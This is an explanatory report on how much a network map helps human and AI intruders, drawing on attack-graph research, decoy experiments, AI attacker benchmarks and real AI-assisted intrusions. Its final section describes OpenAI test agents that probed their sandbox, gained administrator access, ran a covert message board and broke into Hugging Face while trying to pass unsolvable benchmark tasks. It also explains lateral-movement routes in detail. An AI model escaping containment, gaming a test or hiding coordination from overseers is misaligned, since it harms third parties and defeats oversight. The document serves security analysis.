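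A way to give up might have helped just as much. When researchers added instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment failed, it did so in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had broken its target by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the description in its prompt out of date. More description would hardly have helped, because the agent had already recognised the problem and tried to abort. The abort command didn't work, then or on seven more attempts during the run.

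A map can also become wrong because the system it describes changes. At Fernley, a note naming the column that the report reads from Stock would have been correct on Friday and wrong on Monday. An agent that checked the database would notice quickly, but one that trusted the note might conclude that the stock figures had been deleted and try to restore them from a backup, overwriting the weekend's sales. Maps that software generates from monitoring data can keep up with some of these changes, but a text file stays out of date until somebody edits it.

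A false entry can also go unnoticed for a long time, because reading it doesn't cause an error. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident in the July disclosure had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident, which Anthropic had not yet found in July, went undetected for about seven months. A wrong description may do more harm than none. Anthropic suggests that telling Claude it had no internet access may have led it to doubt that the systems it saw were real, though Anthropic has not compared this with a prompt that didn't mention internet access.

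Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to check that the exercise can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. It also wants boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. The claim becomes false if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, but the instruction still applies. Fernley could do the same with its map. A weekend update made the column name wrong, but an instruction to ask before changing anything in Stock would still have applied.

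## Why do intruders work to learn a network?

Someone who has just broken into a company's network is in much the same position as an agent that starts work without a map. The intruder controls one machine and knows how databases and mail servers work in general, but doesn't know which nearby systems matter or how to get into them. Security researchers studied how intruders deal with this well before companies began giving maps to agents, and their work helps estimate how useful a ready-made map would be to an intruder.

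### What intruders collect

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue sorts intruders' methods by purpose. One purpose is discovery, which means exploring a network from inside, and the catalogue lists 34 techniques for it. Many of them produce part of an environment map. Listing the other machines on the network gives part of a topology map. Listing the accounts, the groups they belong to and the groups with elevated permissions gives part of a credential map, without the secrets. Intruders often use tools that come with the operating system, so their exploration can look like ordinary administration.

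If the company has already written the answers down, an intruder can read them instead. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data from Information Repositories* (2018) covers wikis, shared folders, code repositories and chat platforms. It lists information that intruders may want from them, including network diagrams, architecture diagrams, technical documentation and credentials for test systems, which is close to a description of an environment map. MITRE classifies this as collection, the gathering of useful material, rather than discovery. The version for industrial systems describes how Chinese state-sponsored intruders searched the document stores of oil and gas companies for system manuals from 2011 to 2013.

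A more recent campaign shows how much effort intruders will put into learning a network. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. Before each break-in, the group studied the target's network topology, security measures, key staff and usual working patterns. The agencies think this helped it go unnoticed. In some cases, it may have avoided using stolen credentials outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd.

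Once inside, the group did little but explore, although it kept access to some networks for at least five years. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the advisory as saying that in one case the group stole compressed files that included diagrams and documentation of industrial control equipment. The group also copied the central database where a Windows network stores its accounts and scrambled passwords. It probably did this to one victim three times in four years. CISA says the group repeated the thefts to keep access to current accounts, so a stolen credential map seems to go out of date as a company's own does.

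The agencies believe that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis, but nobody has measured how much the diagrams would have helped. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with agencies from a dozen other countries, warns more tentatively that intruders in telecommunications networks "may target" providers' diagrams and inventories. It also notes that these intruders get the settings of network devices either from files already stored in the network or by surveying the devices. A stored description can therefore save intruders work that they could have done anyway.

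### An attack graph for eight systems

How much work it saves depends on the routes through the network, which defenders find by drawing attack graphs. Suppose an intruder controls Reports at Fernley Tools and wants the payroll data. Three of Fernley's twelve connections lead out of Reports, to Orders, Stock and Mail, and none leads on from there. Only Backup connects to Payroll, and nothing connects to Backup. Judging by the connections alone, the intruder can reach at most four systems, counting Reports, and Payroll isn't one of them.

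But an attack graph also has to include the accounts that people and programs use to log in. Suppose Fernley has made two careless choices. The reporting account has administrator rights on the Stock server, although the report only needs to read stock levels. And Dana, who looks after the servers, stays logged in to Stock with an account that also controls Backup.

The graph has a point for each system and each account. An arrow goes from a system to every account that is logged in on it, because whoever controls the system can act as that account. An arrow also goes from each account to every system it can open. The arrows lead from Reports to the reporting account, then to Stock, Dana's account, Backup, the backup account and Payroll. The administrator rights matter because permission to read a database would not let the intruder take over other people's logins on its server.

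The backup account also opens Customers, so the intruder can now reach seven systems instead of four, all except Shop. If Dana used her powerful account only on her own computer, one arrow would disappear and the intruder could again reach only four.

The intruder can reach seven systems with or without a map. A map without secrets changes only the effort of finding the route, which can be measured in login attempts. Without a map, the intruder might try the reporting account on all seven other systems, then Dana's account on the four that are still closed, then the backup account on the last three. This takes up to 14 attempts, 8 of which fail, and each failure is a chance for somebody to notice. A topology map would show which systems Reports connects to and that Backup is the way to Payroll. A credential map would also show that Dana has access to both Stock and Backup.

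| What the intruder has | Systems within reach | Login attempts needed to open Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 7 | up to 14 |
| Topology map | 7 | up to 5 |
| Topology and credential maps, no secrets | 7 | 3 |
| Map with a working login for every system | 8 | 1 |

The map with logins spares intruders the search and also lets them get into more systems. They can now get into Shop, which no chain of logins led to, as long as the network lets Reports connect to it.

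In practice, effort and reach are harder to separate. An intruder who has only a week, or who gets caught after the fifth failed login, never enters every system within their reach. Even a map with no passwords increases the number of systems that intruder is likely to enter.

### How far one machine can lead

Fernley's two mistakes would be easy to find and fix, but a large organisation can have thousands like them. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, studied one with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. When an employee logged in, her machine received a digital ticket that let it act on her behalf without repeatedly asking for her password. An intruder who took over the machine could use the ticket on every other machine where she had administrator rights, find more people's tickets there, and repeat the process. The researchers call this an identity snowball attack.

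Researchers built an attack graph from eight and a half days of records in March 2007. Its roughly 4.5 million arrows showed who had logged in where, who belonged to which group, and which people and groups could administer which machines. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had used in that period. From 981 of them, an intruder could have taken over more than 1,000 others.

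That figure assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an intruder who waits will eventually get their tickets. The researchers also tested the assumption most favourable to the defenders, that each ticket disappears immediately after the login and no login ever happens again. Even then, an intruder starting from a typical machine could take over more than 700 machines in a day and more than 1,000 in four days.

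Their system, Heat-ray, looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into separate parts. It proposes these to an administrator, learns from the answers which kinds of change are acceptable, and proposes more. Over ten rounds it made 9,000 proposals, and the researchers accepted 1,745 of them, using guidelines they had worked out with the organisation's administrators. The whole process took less than three hours. The number of sampled machines that could start a large attack fell from 981 to 453 after the first round and to 41 after the tenth, a drop of 96%. The researchers calculated these reductions by removing the accepted arrows from the graph. The data come from a single organisation and are nearly two decades old.

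The accepted changes were mostly minor. On some machines, groups with thousands of members had administrator rights. Some automated scripts logged in everywhere with a powerful account, and some administrators used such accounts on machines where they didn't need to. But the defenders, too, needed the whole graph to find the changes that mattered. When the researchers instead used simple rules, such as removing rights from large groups that had them on many machines and limiting where powerful accounts could log in, a large attack could still start from more than 240 of the 1,000 machines.

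Dunagan and colleagues analysed only one organisation in detail because the data was so sensitive, describing it as "a map for how to compromise these machines". They recommended guarding the database, since it might contain routes that an intruder would not discover alone. But they also warned administrators to close all the routes rather than rely on them being hard to find. They mention earlier research on slowing this kind of attack by obscuring the addresses of the other machines. Unlike closing routes, this would not stop an intruder who already has the full map.

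### Planning with and without the map

Researchers who automate penetration testing, in which a company has its own network attacked to find the weaknesses, have described the value of a map more formally. A full map gives the software that plans the attack the requirements and result of each action. Taking over Stock, for example, requires the reporting account and gives access to Dana's. Finding a sequence of actions that ends at Payroll is then an ordinary planning problem. In a case as simple as Fernley's, it is much like finding the shortest route on a road map. Jörg Hoffmann noted in a 2015 survey that commercial testing tools had planned this way since 2010, and that the method does not account for how little a real attacker knows.

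In 2012, Carlos Sarraute, Olivier Buffet and Hoffmann modelled that ignorance directly, by treating the attack as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The planner in a POMDP doesn't know the true state of the world, so it gives a probability to every state that is possible. An action may change the world, reveal something about it, or both, and the planner revises its probabilities after each one. Suppose it gives probability b(s) to network s, and P(o | s) is the chance that a scan of that network would return the result o. After seeing o, the new probability is

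b′(s) = P(o | s) b(s) / Σ P(o | r) b(r),

where the sum covers every possible network r. A scan therefore becomes a move with its own costs and benefits, and the planner has to decide when it is worth making.

This problem is much harder, because a complete plan must cover every possible series of results. Even an intruder who knew the names of Fernley's eight systems would have to consider 56 possible connections from one system to another, and so 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible topology maps. Sarraute and his colleagues found that exact solutions did not scale to whole networks, so they solved the problem for individual machines and combined the results into an attack on the network.

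Real intruders can manage without a perfect plan, though, and a simple calculation better shows how much a map helps them. Suppose Dana's login is equally likely to be on any of the three systems that Reports connects to, and each system the intruder searches carries a 10% risk of discovery. With a map, the intruder searches only the right one and has a 90% chance of staying unnoticed. Without it, they need two searches on average, and the chance falls to 81%. If there were 300 systems to search, the chance would be 3% without the map and still 90% with it.

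These risks are invented, and a sensible intruder would search the most likely places first. But the calculation suggests that a map helps an intruder most in a large network where searching is dangerous. It helps less if the intruder can explore quietly and with little effort, so an AI attacker's skill at exploring matters a lot to the argument about giving agents maps.

### Detecting an intruder who knows the way

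Exploring a network is dangerous for an intruder partly because defenders watch for it. Vallabhaneni and colleagues tuned SENTINEL-RL's login-burst alarm to catch intruders who try credentials on many machines at once. An intruder with a map of Fernley needs only three logins, which would not set off the alarm.

Another approach is to look for the intruder's route. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) uses records that companies commonly keep to draw a graph of the logins between their machines, then searches it for suspicious sequences. At Fernley, a login from Reports to Stock is routine, and so is one by Dana from Stock to Backup. Together, they might show that somebody reached Stock with one account and then switched to Dana's to reach Backup. Hopper produced fewer than nine alerts a day. Ho and colleagues report that the best earlier systems would have raised nearly eight times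 as many false alarms to catch the same number of attacks.

This kind of detection should still work against an intruder whose map contains no secrets, because they can skip the exploring but still have to follow the same chain of logins. An intruder with a working password for Payroll can log straight in and leave no chain, so the defenders would have to notice that Reports had never connected to Payroll before.

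### What false information costs an intruder

Intruders can also form a false picture of the network, and some defenders add decoys to mislead them. A decoy is a fake machine, credential or map entry that no legitimate task uses, so touching it raises an alarm. In the Tularosa experiments, run mostly in 2017, more than 130 professional penetration testers each spent a day attacking a copy of the same test network. *The Tularosa Study*, which sets out the design, describes the experiment as the largest of its kind with professional testers.

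Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 testers, who started with a foothold inside a network and instructions to learn as much as they could about valuable targets. All the testers faced 50 real machines. About half also faced 50 decoys, which responded to scans almost exactly as real machines did but which nobody could break into. The researchers warned some testers in each group that there might be deception on the network. The last column below counts failure messages from the attack that testers used most.

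| Group | Testers | Average successful attacks reported | Failure messages, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 1,121 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 1,092 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 3,015 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 1,098 |

Testers who faced decoys reported far fewer successes. Half of the machines their scans found were decoys, and 52% of the commands they aimed at a specific machine went to decoys, about the same as if they had chosen at random. They targeted an average of 22.8 real machines, compared with 32.0 for testers without decoys. All of them set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys.

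The testers who had decoys but no warning saw nearly three times as many failure messages as any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these testers kept repeating attacks that could not work and blamed themselves or their tools. This explanation fits what testers said in an earlier pilot study, but the difference between the groups is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the relatively small number of occurrences.

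The warning did not help testers avoid the decoys. Warned testers chose an average of 3.4 decoys as targets for the main attack tool, twice as many as unwarned testers, and set off their first alarm after about 12 minutes instead of 21, but the effect of the warning alone was not statistically significant. Warned testers may have gone looking for the deception. Some who were warned when there were no decoys blamed deception for their failures, and one complained of "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere".

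Some of the lost time probably came from the larger number of machines rather than the false information. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, acknowledges that adding the decoys doubled the number of targets, which made the task longer and harder. The testers also had only one day, whereas over half said their usual jobs last a week or more. With more time, they might have spotted more decoys. Because no human defenders were watching, they also had less reason to be careful than a real intruder would.

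A separate experiment, Moonraker, supports the main result. Fewer participants completed their task when the researchers used deception, and those participants spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as to real machines.

The Tularosa experiment can show how much false information hinders an intruder, but it can't show the benefit of true information because none of the testers received a true map. The pilot study comes closer to showing that benefit. A team of three professionals attacked a working research network four times, roughly six months apart. The first time, they didn't know about the decoys and went for whatever looked most vulnerable, so the decoys received 83% of the attacks despite making up 19% of the machines. The second time, they knew there were decoys and changed their targets, but still couldn't tell which machines were real. Before the third attempt, the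 researchers removed the decoys without telling the team, who then confidently identified some real machines as fake.

For the fourth attempt, Ferguson-Walter and her colleagues gave the team the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The team still found the decoys harder to identify than they expected, but they now knew what triggered an alarm, and they avoided detection. To do so, they had to use slower, older methods and stop sending traffic over the network. Practice from the earlier attempts may explain some of the improvement. A product's user guide doesn't list which machines in a particular network are fake, so the team seems to have stayed hidden by learning how the alarms worked, without having an accurate map.

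## How much does knowing the network help an AI attacker?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs an AI attacker on the same network with and without a true map and compares the results. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Incalmo*. Their system attacks a whole network so that its owner can find the weaknesses before a real attacker does. After testing it, they removed parts of it, including access to its maps, and measured how much worse it did.

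### A planner and its map

In Incalmo, the language model only plans. It picks from five general tasks, such as scanning part of the network or moving to another machine. Ordinary programs that the researchers wrote then carry out each task and send back the result.

The planning model can query two services that keep track of the network. One is a database of everything the system has found so far, such as machines and what runs on them. The other is an attack graph, which searches that database for possible routes to a target. Together they amount to a map of the environment, but the attacker builds it during the attack. At the start, the model has its goal and little more than the range of addresses visible from outside the network.

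At Fernley Tools, such a system would begin with an almost empty map and fill it in by exploring. If it had a map that Fernley had written for its own agent, it would have the route to Payroll from the start.

### Taking the map away

Singer and colleagues built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, some of them modelled on real break-ins. Each attack system had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network, and it succeeded if it got at least one of the valuable machines or files in any attempt. Incalmo, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. The best earlier system, which had the same model write every command itself, succeeded on 3.

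That standard is generous. Incalmo got everything of value on only 9 networks, and at least half on 21. But its successful attacks took only 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers ran reduced versions on ten of the networks, with ten different models as planner.

| Version | General tasks | Map services open to the planner | Successes on 10 networks |
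|---|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | Yes | Yes | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| Map services hidden | Yes | No | 1 to 5 fewer than the full version |
| General tasks removed | No | Yes | 0 with every model |
| Best earlier system | No | No | 2 |

Most of the gap between 37 and 3 therefore can't be credited to maps. When the planner had the map services but not the general tasks, it had to assemble its attacks from 19 smaller fixed steps, and it never succeeded. The map helped only an attacker that could already act on it, so no particular share of the 34 extra networks can sensibly be attributed to maps.

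The earlier system's mistakes also suggest that lack of skill was the larger problem. In the networks the researchers examined closely, 47% to 90% of its commands had nothing to do with a successful attack, and it got 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks wrong. A map might have prevented some of the irrelevant commands, but others attacked services with no weakness to exploit, and a topology map doesn't show which services are weak. A map also wouldn't have corrected the relevant tasks that the system carried out badly.

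### What the comparison measured

The loss of one to five networks is the closest available measure of how much knowing the network helps an attacker, but it is imperfect in several ways.

The services were hidden only from the planner. The programs that carried out the tasks could still use them, so the program that moved to a new machine still looked up a route in the attack graph. Removing the map from the whole system might have hurt the attacker's performance more.

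The planner also lost few facts, because it still received the result of each task and the services contained only what the system had found out during the attack. It did lose an organised place to look things up. That could matter a great deal in a long attack, because a model that keeps everything in its prompt soon has a lot of irrelevant text to read. In one attack by the earlier system, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file locations. So the test may measure the value of good notes more than the value of new information.

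The test also covered only ten networks, with five attempts at each, so a difference of one network could easily be chance. To illustrate the effect, Singer and colleagues compare GPT-4o mini without the services, which succeeded on three networks, to the larger GPT-4o, which had the services and succeeded on eight. Some of that difference may come from the change of model.

We can learn more about maps in the ordinary sense from two details of the attacks. In an emulation of the 2017 break-in at Equifax, an American credit bureau, the planner first took over a web server that gave it no way to get further, then a second one, where it found credentials for the databases. With an accurate map, it would have gone straight to the second server. The three networks on which Incalmo failed all had to be explored from inside as well as outside, and the model didn't seem to understand that a network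 can look different from different places. The researchers think that adding the network's internal boundaries and access rules to the attack graph could fix this, which amounts to giving the system a better topology map. They haven't tested the idea.

Other failures happened even though the information was available. In many attempts, the planner stopped before reaching the remaining targets when it could have queried the attack graph for more routes. In one run with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, the planner broke into the same 15 web servers twice, wasting 35 minutes.

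### Exploring without anybody watching

The networks had no defenders, which is probably the study's most important limit for anyone asking about maps, since a map should help most when searching is dangerous. In these tests a failed attempt wasted only a little time, so Incalmo could scan everything, take over a useless server and carry on. The tests can't show how much a map would help against defenders, who might also catch an attacker with a map.

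The ten planners are also old models, from 2024 and 2025, and Incalmo used only publicly known weaknesses. A better model might explore so efficiently that a map saves it little effort. Or it might benefit more from the map, since the older planners often didn't look at theirs.

### Newer models on several machines

Results from 2026 show what more recent models can do, but not how a different amount of information would affect what they do. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that already control one machine can establish access that survives restarts and the loss of the original credentials. In 65 of the tasks, the agent had to do this on other machines, which it couldn't contact directly. Each agent had three attempts at each task.

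| Model | Ran something on at least one target | Ran something on every target | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 33.8% | 29.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.7% | 33.8% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.8% | 33.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 67.7% | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 38.5% | 15.4% | 10.8% |

All five agents did much worse on the last target than on the first. The lack of a map probably isn't the main reason, though it could produce that pattern. According to the benchmark's formal description, the agent receives its starting permissions, the state of the environment and the goal, and only the scoring checks are secret. The agents also did poorly on 203 tasks confined to a single machine, where there is almost no network to know about, and the best agent completed fewer than half of them. The largest drop in success on these tasks came after agents had prepared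 their files correctly, when they had to get the machine's own software to accept them.

The two best models had nearly the same overall scores but were good at different kinds of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 40.0% of the tasks that involved working through a central management system, compared with 22.5% for GLM-5.2. On tasks that required passing through a chain of machines, GLM-5.2 completed 46.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 13.3%. A map of such a chain might therefore help one model more than another.

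Chen and colleagues found that ordinary security controls cut every model's successes by between two-thirds and three-quarters. They ran 128 tasks with the controls off and then on, and the models' success rates fell from 18.8–40.6% to 5.5–13.3%. The agents often mistook a refusal for an ordinary error and repeated nearly the same command. These controls restricted what an agent could do, whatever it knew. No experiment has shown an effect of that size from restricting what an attacker knows.

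The UK's AI Security Institute tracks AI models' progress with a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to fully compromise. In research it published in March 2026, the average number of steps that models completed on a fixed budget rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. This network has no active defenders either, and the institute compared models and budgets, so the results don't measure how much knowing the network helps. They do show that AI attackers can improve a great deal without being told more about the network.

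### Reconnaissance in real attacks

Criminals and spies now use AI agents to attack real organisations, and reports of these attacks give some idea of how much of the work is exploration.

In November 2025 Anthropic described GTG-1002, a campaign by a group that it believes works for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people made a few important decisions. In one successful break-in, Claude mapped the internal network, picked out the most valuable systems and worked out which stolen credentials opened which services. So the attackers had a topology map and a credential map that nobody had given them. However, Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work.

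A case from September 2026 shows the speed of such mapping more clearly. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack on a client that the team helped respond. The attacker's agents did in less than 10 hours what would normally take human operators about two weeks. Here too, the attacker built its own map. One agent mapped the company's internal services while others searched its code for passwords. The agents shared their findings in text files and finished by writing an 80-page audit of the company's weaknesses.

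Unit 42 places the mapping in the first of five stages but doesn't say how many of the ten hours it took. If it took a third, a ready-made map would have saved the agents about three hours, whereas human intruders who spent a third of two weeks exploring would have saved nearly five days. The faster attackers explore, the less time a map can save them. A map could still lower an agent's risk of discovery, because every wrong attempt leaves a trace, however quickly the agent makes it.

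Another set of attacks gives an idea of how many traces an AI attacker leaves. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, followed campaigns in which attackers used agents to automate break-ins across different kinds of system. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports more than ten of these campaigns between July and September. The attackers first got into a vulnerable website and then handed over to an agent. One agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, or one every ten or eleven seconds. After gaining its first foothold, it did reconnaissance and then mapped the victim's cloud accounts, website and databases. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands.

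Faisal describes much of the 140-minute attack as exploration. An accurate map might have replaced a good part of it, leaving defenders fewer commands to notice. But an agent still has to check that a map is right, and some commands are riskier than others, so the amount of exploration doesn't measure how much a map would have helped.

Other attackers never got far enough for an internal map to matter. In a campaign that Unit 42 reported in July 2026, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, but Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, according to IT Brew. When an attack failed, the attacker's agent looked up other known weaknesses and moved on to more promising ones. This reconnaissance concerned flaws in internet-facing systems, and a description of the internal network would seldom help with those flaws.

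Attackers did better in the operations described in Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Human operators ran 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations, and investigators found unauthorised access or data retrieval at 10, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). Ten out of 19 isn't a reliable success rate, because Unit 42 couldn't link every operation to a particular target.

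### Looking for credentials instead of routes

Some attackers use agents to search for credentials before they enter any network. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes agents that searched public code for secrets belonging to business applications. Anyone with such a secret can act as the application inside the organisation that uses it. The agents then used this access for various further actions.

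*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that from 28 October, Microsoft's researchers saw one internet address signing in to several organisations with stolen credentials that were still valid. In one case, the attackers took data and more credentials. They had searched for secrets first, and each valid one let them into an organisation without having to find another way in. An intruder who had Fernley's map with logins would be in the same position. The campaign is better evidence about the danger of leaving secrets in a map than about the danger of the map itself.

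Later in November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named several groups that had used the same AI attack software to speed up work they were already doing. It lists network reconnaissance as part of that work, along with attacks on credentials and websites. So even experienced groups find reconnaissance worth automating, which suggests that it takes up a meaningful part of their effort.

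These reports are all biased because they can cover only attacks that somebody noticed. An intruder who already had a map and went straight to one database would be harder to notice and might never appear in them. The reports could therefore be missing the cases in which a map helped most.

### A rough size for the effect

AI attackers can clearly succeed without a ready-made map, as OpenAI's agents also did at Hugging Face in July 2026. How much a map would add is much less certain. If the Incalmo result carried over, hiding the map from the planner would mean between one and five fewer successes in every ten networks, which could be a slight handicap or the loss of most successes. A map that a company has written itself might help more than that, because it would include systems the attacker hadn't found yet and would matter more when defenders are watching. It might also help less, because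 current models explore far better than the ones in the test, and a map doesn't give them the skill to take over a machine.

So far, skill and access have larger measured effects than knowledge of the network. Incalmo had no successes without its general tasks, and switching on security controls reduced the newer agents' successes by at least two-thirds. Both results come from direct comparisons, but the effect of network knowledge hasn't yet been tested as directly.

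## What did OpenAI's agents do without a map in July 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were misaligned and were looking for a way to pass a test that many of them could not pass as intended. No person directed the individual steps, and no outsider had hijacked the agents. They had no map of Hugging Face's network. The incident can't show how much a map would have helped, because no comparable group of agents had one. But the agents left a long record of how they learned their surroundings, and both companies have published what they noticed at the time.

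OpenAI's technical report is the fullest account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give a second account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI's offices for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to do much of the reading. They caught some of its errors and expect that they missed others. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

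### What the agents knew

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that normally block attacks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computer environment with no direct connection to the internet. It could install software from a package service inside OpenAI's network, and many other runs used the same service. Until early July, the agents shared a credential for that service. In late June, some of them used the credential and a flaw in the service to get administrator access.

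OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but the agents discovered from traces of activity in the package service that others were running at the same time. They also worked out for themselves that Hugging Face might store material about their tasks.

OpenAI's agents were wrong about how they would be graded. After reading the paper that describes the benchmark, they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, but OpenAI had not set up that check. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader. If so, their mistake about the grading was part of the reason Hugging Face was harmed. An agent with a true account of the grading could have cheated on its own task more easily, but would have had much less reason to break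 into Hugging Face.

One coordinating agent also hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be running the programs it was supposed to attack, and it sent other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and it seems to have dropped the idea. An accurate topology map would have shown whether there was a connection before any agent broke in.

### Why they went looking

Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Many of them probably have no legitimate solution, because not every flaw in a program can be exploited. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators put the share of impossible tasks at 30% to 40%. An agent stuck on such a task could keep working, in some cases for days, and the longer OpenAI let a model work, the more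 likely it was to start probing its sandbox.

This behavior had begun in training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal research model responsible for most of the attack, and found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure became more common as the run went on. In one training task, an agent had to save a social media post with a particular time, but the interface could not set the time. The agent explored its environment, found it had far more access than anyone intended, and changed the time another way. It received a reward for this, which makes a model more likely to explore the next time a tool is missing.

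A map would not have supplied the missing tool or made an impossible task possible. Letting the agents give up might have helped more, as it did when Anthropic tried it on its own model. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it provides with its coding product could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI doesn't attribute that drop to any change in what the agents knew about the network. The agents in July had one relevant instruction, to use only the specified flaw, and they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

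### A map made by hundreds of agents

The agents first left notes for one another in the spring, during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file wrote a message into the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board.

OpenAI erased that board on 6 July when it rebuilt the package service after an outage. Testing resumed the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents had started another board. The research model had trained partly while the first board existed, so it probably retained what it had learned about leaving notes even after OpenAI erased them.

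The main board appeared late that evening. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of the board was an environment map that the agents built as they worked. They posted working credentials, the systems they had reached and the approaches that had failed. The coordinating agent looking for a connection to its task asked for negative results as well as positive ones. When a Hugging Face credential stopped working, an agent reported this on the board.

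Wijk and colleagues describe one case in which the shared record clearly saved work. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, which sent over its notes. After reading them, the new agent reasoned that it didn't need to check a piece of source code because the founder had already been through it. Notes could save intruders work at Fernley in the same way. The first intruder might need up to 14 login attempts to open Payroll, but if it wrote down the route, the next would need only 3.

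The notes also outlasted the agents that wrote them. Hugging Face observed that the intruders rebuilt their tools and carried on, even though each temporary environment they used started from scratch. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secrets that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service. They used these to regain administrator access, then read 956 secrets in the service where OpenAI stores them.

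The overall effect of the cooperation is harder to judge. Wijk and colleagues believe the group did things that even a very long-running agent probably could not have done alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But the agents also got into conflicts, and much of the coordination may have distracted them. By 13 July, they had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

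### From one machine to several clusters

On 10 July, an agent searching the internet found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, an agent obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems from one of the company's servers, and these were on the board within half an hour. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share rose to over 90% once another agent confirmed that the method worked.

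That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face worker, a machine that processes datasets. The agents then installed a program on more workers. Each time the program started on a new worker, it sent back a description of the machine and its network, so the agents' map grew with every machine they took over.

Around midnight, an agent used a stolen credential to query the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines that run as a unit. The tool returned a list of about 54 clusters. The credential's account had administrator rights on several of them because of a configuration mistake, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agent therefore got a topology map and a powerful login at almost the same time, which is close to what an intruder would get from Fernley's full map with credentials.

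The agents took under 13 hours to get from running commands on one worker to administrative access across several clusters. For the last part of that time, they had a list from the defenders' own software and a login that worked more widely than it should have, so the figure does not measure how long capable agents need to explore an unknown network.

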